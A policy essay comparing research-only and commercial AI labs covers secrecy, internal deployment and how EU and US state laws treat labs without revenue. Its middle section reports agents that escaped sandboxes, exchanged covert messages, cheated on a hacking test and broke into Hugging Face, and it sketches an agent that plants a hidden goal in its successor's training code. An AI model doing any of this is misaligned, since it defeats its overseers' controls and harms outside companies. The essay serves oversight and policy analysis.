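Researchers could learn more by comparing developers that differ in only one respect. A research-only developer close to the frontier is in the race to superintelligence without selling products, while a company that sells modest models to businesses is outside that race. If sales cause carelessness, the research-only developer should be more careful than a commercial developer with equally capable models. The table lists other measures that could help.

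| What to measure | What to expect if products are the cause | What to expect if racing is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | It shrinks before a promised launch, even with no rival close | It shrinks when a rival is about to catch up |
| Care with models that only staff use | Better than with models for sale | No better |
| Safety's share of research compute | It falls when customers need more chips | It falls when a rival takes the lead |
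| Companies with products but far from the frontier | They cut corners too | They are more careful |

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update fits the view that selling products makes developers less careful, while Anthropic's change to its scaling policy fits the view that racing does. The incidents behind the 2026 pauses involved models in testing or training that weren't serving customers, so they look more like a result of rapid research than of sales. But the companies were developing many of those models to sell, and the effects of racing and selling are hard to separate when the same model is used for both.

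Developers would have to disclose more for anyone to make these comparisons properly. They don't routinely publish how long each test took, who asked for more time or how much compute safety staff requested and received. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could record all of this, and SSI could let someone do the same. Anthropic's listing also makes a before-and-after comparison possible. If its testing periods get shorter before quarterly results, even when no rival is about to release a model, that would be good evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI could serve as a comparison while it stays private.

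## Is it safer to build advanced AI in private and release it late?

A lab that releases nothing keeps its models away from criminals and competitors, but also from regulators and the people who will have to adapt to them. Secrecy is both most useful and most dangerous when the lab is far ahead of everyone else. Models can also do harm before they are released. Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 began while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing models internally.

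### The case for holding back

Outsiders can't use a lab's private models to commit fraud or break into computers unless they steal them. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 couldn't have done so if Anthropic had never offered it to the public, though they might have used another company's model. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which seemed only slightly worse at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block such uses. Withholding Mythos may have given companies time to repair their software, but only until a competitor caught up.

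Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy. Competitors can ask a released model millions of questions and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. They can't do this with an unreleased model, but they can still hire the people who built it. A private lab with the world's most capable model would be an obvious target for spies, and a lab the size of SSI has few people to protect the model.

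Releases can also push competitors to move faster. Google merged its two AI labs five months after ChatGPT appeared, a decision it is unlikely to have made if ChatGPT had stayed secret. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing game, teams also take fewer risks when they know less about one another's capabilities. But in practice, secrets leak, and a company that hears rumours of a breakthrough may overestimate its competitor's lead. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), suggests that companies may stop releasing their best systems because they are racing and don't want competitors to learn from them. Secrecy would then make the race harder to see but would not slow it.

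### The case against

People can't easily prepare for a technology they have never seen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best AI systems become twice as capable every six months. When a private lab finally releases its model, the public faces a jump of:

jump = 2^(lead in months ÷ 6)

A lab's lead is how far it is ahead of the best model already available. Releasing a model with a six-month lead doubles the capability available to the public, while a three-year lead multiplies it by 64. A lab with no lead causes no jump, even if it has released nothing for ten years, because other companies have kept releasing models.

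A research-only lab would therefore take society by surprise only if it got well ahead of other developers. Withholding its model would also prevent the most misuse in that situation, because without such a lead, criminals could use another developer's model instead.

The best reply is that a lab can prepare people without giving everyone access. It can publish results, demonstrate its system to governments and let a few organisations use it first. The US government has already asked for something similar with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI opened to the public about two weeks after announcing the government's involvement. Hiscott and colleagues report that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. A few weeks may be enough to fix the most urgent software flaws, but schools, courts and employers change much more slowly, and they learn mainly by using a technology. Ilya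 Sutskever has grown more supportive of deployment, partly for a similar reason.

#### Checking a lab's claims

As with SSI, outsiders have to take a private lab's word for how safe its models are. Defenders of secrecy can reply that outside testers can examine a model without a public release. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, before its launch and found ways around its protections against hacking requests "within hours". OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before the launch. After the launch, however, several users reported that the model had deleted their files without permission, which the outside testing hadn't prevented. An OpenAI employee said such cases were very rare and came from unsafe settings.

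A lab that keeps its models private can replace some public scrutiny by inviting outsiders to test them, but only if the testers are capable and can publish what they find. Commercial developers have a similar secrecy problem, because customers see only the version on sale, not the more capable models staff may be using.

#### Power in one organisation

Stix and colleagues worry most about what a lab could do with an AI system that can replace AI researchers. They describe a company that goes from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions and quickly pulls ahead of its competitors. If it did this in private, it could gain enormous economic and political power before governments noticed, and might eventually be able to disrupt democratic institutions.

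The best reply is that selling access shares very little of this power. A commercial developer keeps the model's weights, decides who may use it and can reserve the best version for itself. Publishing the weights would share much more, but then nobody could withdraw the model from criminals. Still, sales give the public some warning, because customers, journalists and competitors can see roughly what the developer's models can do, and a sudden rise in revenue is hard to hide. A research-only lab could become just as powerful without any of these signs.

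### What happens inside the lab

Internal deployment, when only a lab's own staff use a model, can go on for a long time even at companies with products. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech program Voice Engine more than a year before releasing it publicly. A lab that planned to release nothing before superintelligence would use all its earlier systems only internally.

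Staff often use models with fewer safeguards than customers get. Researchers may need a "helpful-only" model, for instance, which developers train to obey every request, including harmful ones. An internal agent may also have far more access than a public chatbot:

- It can read the lab's code, research and security procedures.
- It can write code for the next model or change its training data.
- It can run experiments on the lab's chips and put its own code into use.

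Letting AI agents both write and review training code is risky, even though each permission is useful on its own. Suppose a lab uses an agent to write the training code for its next model and another copy of the same agent to review it. If the agent has a hidden goal its developers don't share, it could write code that gives the next model the same goal, and the reviewer might approve it. Human engineers could check the code too, but they would struggle to keep up if agents wrote most of it. Stix and colleagues concede that their account of internal systems is partly speculative, because companies disclosed so little about them.

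Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal systems may also change continuously. A lab might test an agent in January, then train it further on company code every day and connect it to new tools. By March the January results could be badly out of date, even though no single change seemed large enough to justify another test. A product launch gives even a careless company a deadline for at least some testing. A lab with no launches has to set its own deadlines and keep to them when researchers are in a hurry.

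Internal use has some advantages for safety. A lab knows who its users are, can record everything an agent does and can switch it off without breaking a contract. But companies have weaker incentives to make internal systems safe, because a failure that customers never see does less damage to their reputation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model doesn't have to be for sale to harm another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

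OpenAI had placed the agents in isolated environments, where most were supposed to work alone and without internet access. During training in May, some found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In July OpenAI gave agents a very difficult test of hacking skills. Some got stuck, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data, though nobody had told them to attack it. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

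The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist but hadn't trained them well enough to stop when a task seemed impossible. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but the others continued.

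OpenAI had better protections than the ones it used in these tests. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also had programs that monitor agents' written reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

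People also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how serious this was. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

Other developers have had similar problems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

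#### What this means for a research-only builder

A research-only lab that trains agents could have the same kind of accident, because even without customers it would reward them for completing difficult tasks, run many copies at once and test what they could do. It might also have fewer protections to fall back on. OpenAI developed many of its safeguards for people who use its products, and a lab with no users would have to build them just for its own research.

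A small lab would have fewer agents and fewer people to watch them. In a lab of 50, someone who notices something odd in May probably knows the head of security, so a warning might travel faster than it did at OpenAI. But the lab may have nobody who can investigate a complicated attack at the weekend.

A lab that doesn't have to serve customers could more easily disconnect its agents from the internet, which would remove much of the danger to other companies. But agents that write software need to install programs, and at OpenAI they got out through an internal service that supplied those programs. The lab could copy everything the agents needed onto a separate network, though this would slow its research. Agents could still damage the lab's own systems, as they did at OpenAI, where they took control of a research cluster.

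The lab could also decide not to test hacking skills. It would avoid one risk but wouldn't know whether its agents could escape. Outsiders might not know either. They learned about the July attack when Hugging Face noticed it and went public. If the agents had attacked only the lab that made them, outsiders might not have heard about it.

### Which laws apply to a lab with no revenue?

A hypothetical lab has offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Berlin. It has raised $3 billion and sells nothing. It has trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. Its staff use the model as an agent that writes code and runs experiments, but no one outside the lab has access to it.

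The lab easily passes the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the three American state laws. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Reaching the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The lab's run would cost about $420 million, which it can afford.

#### The EU AI Act

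The EU AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which also includes the software and tools that make the model useful. Developers of general-purpose models have duties once they place a model on the EU market, which the lab never does. Developers of systems can also have duties when they put a system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for their own use. The lab's agent could therefore count as a system in service once staff in Berlin rely on it.

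Two exclusions might help the lab. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so it stops applying once the agent is in regular use. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers AI such as models built for safety experiments, but not agents that speed up commercial development. A lab with no product has a better claim to this exclusion than OpenAI, but if it plans to sell superintelligence, it may struggle to show that science is its only purpose.

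It is harder to tell whether the lab has duties for the model itself. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The invented lab seems to fit this exception, so it probably has no duties for its model. Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create rules of their own, and nobody has tested these boundaries.

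If a court decided that the Act did apply, the lab would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect its model from theft and report serious incidents, because the model was trained with 30 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes such risks. The lab's coding agent would trigger few of the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which are strictest for uses such as hiring.

#### California, New York and Illinois

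California's SB 53 has two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", whatever their income. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from companies under common control, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Money from investors isn't revenue, so a lab without commercial products could train a frontier model and avoid the large developer's duties. Even if interest counted, a lab holding $3 billion at 4 per cent would earn only $120 million a year. Google DeepMind couldn't avoid those duties this way, because Google controls it, but a lab in which Google held only a small stake could.

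The hypothetical lab must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

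New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides duties in almost the same way as California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, and only large developers have to register, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It lacks California's whistleblower protections.

The original RAISE Act would have covered the lab fully. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on the compute for one frontier model and over $100 million in total. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test.

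Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent organisation. This requirement, too, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but audits start in 2028 (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Frontier developers of any size must report critical incidents (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

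| Law | What the lab still has to do | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing for its model while use stays purely internal | Risk assessments and detailed reports on the model |
| California SB 53 | Report critical incidents, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical incidents, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks, registration |
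| Illinois SB 315 | Report critical incidents | Safety framework, yearly audit |

#### How much the remaining duties would reveal

The lab might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Under the California and New York laws, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The July attack caused none of these. A lab also has to report when a model deceives it to get around the lab's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to produce such behaviour. It is debatable whether agents that secretly exchange messages during a hacking test meet this definition.

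The main fines in both laws also apply only to large developers. If the invented lab failed to report an incident, it would break the law but wouldn't face those fines. California's whistleblower rules are stronger because staff can sue even a small developer and recover their legal fees. But the rules protect only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical incidents, which in a lab of 50 could be two or three people.

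Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a lab whose first product is superintelligence would not count as large when it released that product. In California, it would have to publish a basic notice with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it would not have to summarize its risk assessments until after the product had been earning money.

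Releasing a model at least makes violations easier to spot. Hiscott and colleagues report that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of possibly breaking California law by launching Grok 4.5 without the required reports. Anyone could see that the model was out and look for the documents. If a lab keeps a model private, a regulator may not know it exists.

### How governments could oversee private labs

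The simplest improvement would be to count a developer as large if either its revenue or its spending on compute passes a threshold. This would add well-funded labs without releasing established companies from their duties. California could start soon, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. One aim of those updates is for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits a lab with billions of dollars even if it has little revenue.

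Regulators would also need to know which labs to look at. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator often can't demand information from a developer until it knows the developer is covered by the rules, and it may need that information to find out. Registration would help honest labs identify themselves. Governments could also ask chip and cloud companies which customers have bought enough compute to train a model above the threshold.

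#### Reports and audits

Covered labs could then send regulators the summaries of internal risks that California and New York already require from large developers. These summaries are confidential, so a lab could comply without revealing its research to competitors. But regulators don't receive the test data they would need to check them. Both laws also require large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A better rule would name specific events, such as giving an agent permission to change training code or running more than a certain number of agents at once.

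Audits can check such reports, provided the auditors choose what to examine. After the July attack, two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent a combined six days inside OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's account. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, though agents had been leaving messages since May. METR wrote that OpenAI hadn't removed anything else important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This was much better than relying on OpenAI alone, but OpenAI shouldn't have chosen which dates the investigators examined.

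METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An inspector at a research-only lab could monitor large training runs in the same way. This would cost smaller labs more relative to their size, but a lab that can spend $420 million on a training run can afford to host an inspector.

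Stix and colleagues also recommend that developers test for scheming before internal use, limit who can use the most capable systems, set up an internal oversight board and plan with governments for emergencies. A board is less useful in a very small lab, where members would be overseeing close colleagues or even themselves, so such a lab would need outsiders on its board.

California's and New York's laws don't count it as deployment when a developer gives another organisation access to a model mainly to evaluate it. The hypothetical lab could therefore invite METR or a government institute to test its agent without having to publish a report.

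#### A CERN for AI

Some people would prefer governments to build the most advanced AI together, on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay for equipment that none of them would want to buy alone, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. An AI version would be a research-only developer without investors, so it could wait years for results. Several governments could see what it was doing, which would ease the worry about one company gaining power unnoticed.

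CERN can publish its results because particle physics data doesn't help anyone attack a hospital. A public AI project would have to keep some of its models secret, so citizens would depend on their governments to check it. It would also be hard to fund. CERN's annual budget is well over a billion Swiss francs, roughly what OpenAI expects to spend on compute every two weeks in 2026. Companies would keep building their own models unless governments stopped them, so a public project could become one more competitor.

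*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Hiscott and colleagues summarise, deals with competition first. In it, the United States and China stop training new frontier models in 2029 while they set up ways to verify that neither is cheating. Training resumes in 2030 under negotiated rules, with public information about progress. The plan wouldn't require a single shared laboratory and would apply to companies with and without products, but two rival governments would have to trust a verification system that doesn't exist yet.

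SB 53 also creates a group to plan a much smaller public project, a research computing cluster called CalCompute, though only if the state provides the money. CalCompute could help universities and small safety organisations run experiments, but it wouldn't give the public any control over the labs building the most advanced models.

A publicly run AI laboratory would need its own safety rules, because existing ones could fail to cover it. New York's law applies only to people and nongovernmental organisations. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. A government that built advanced AI in New York could therefore have fewer legal duties to report an accident than the hypothetical lab.
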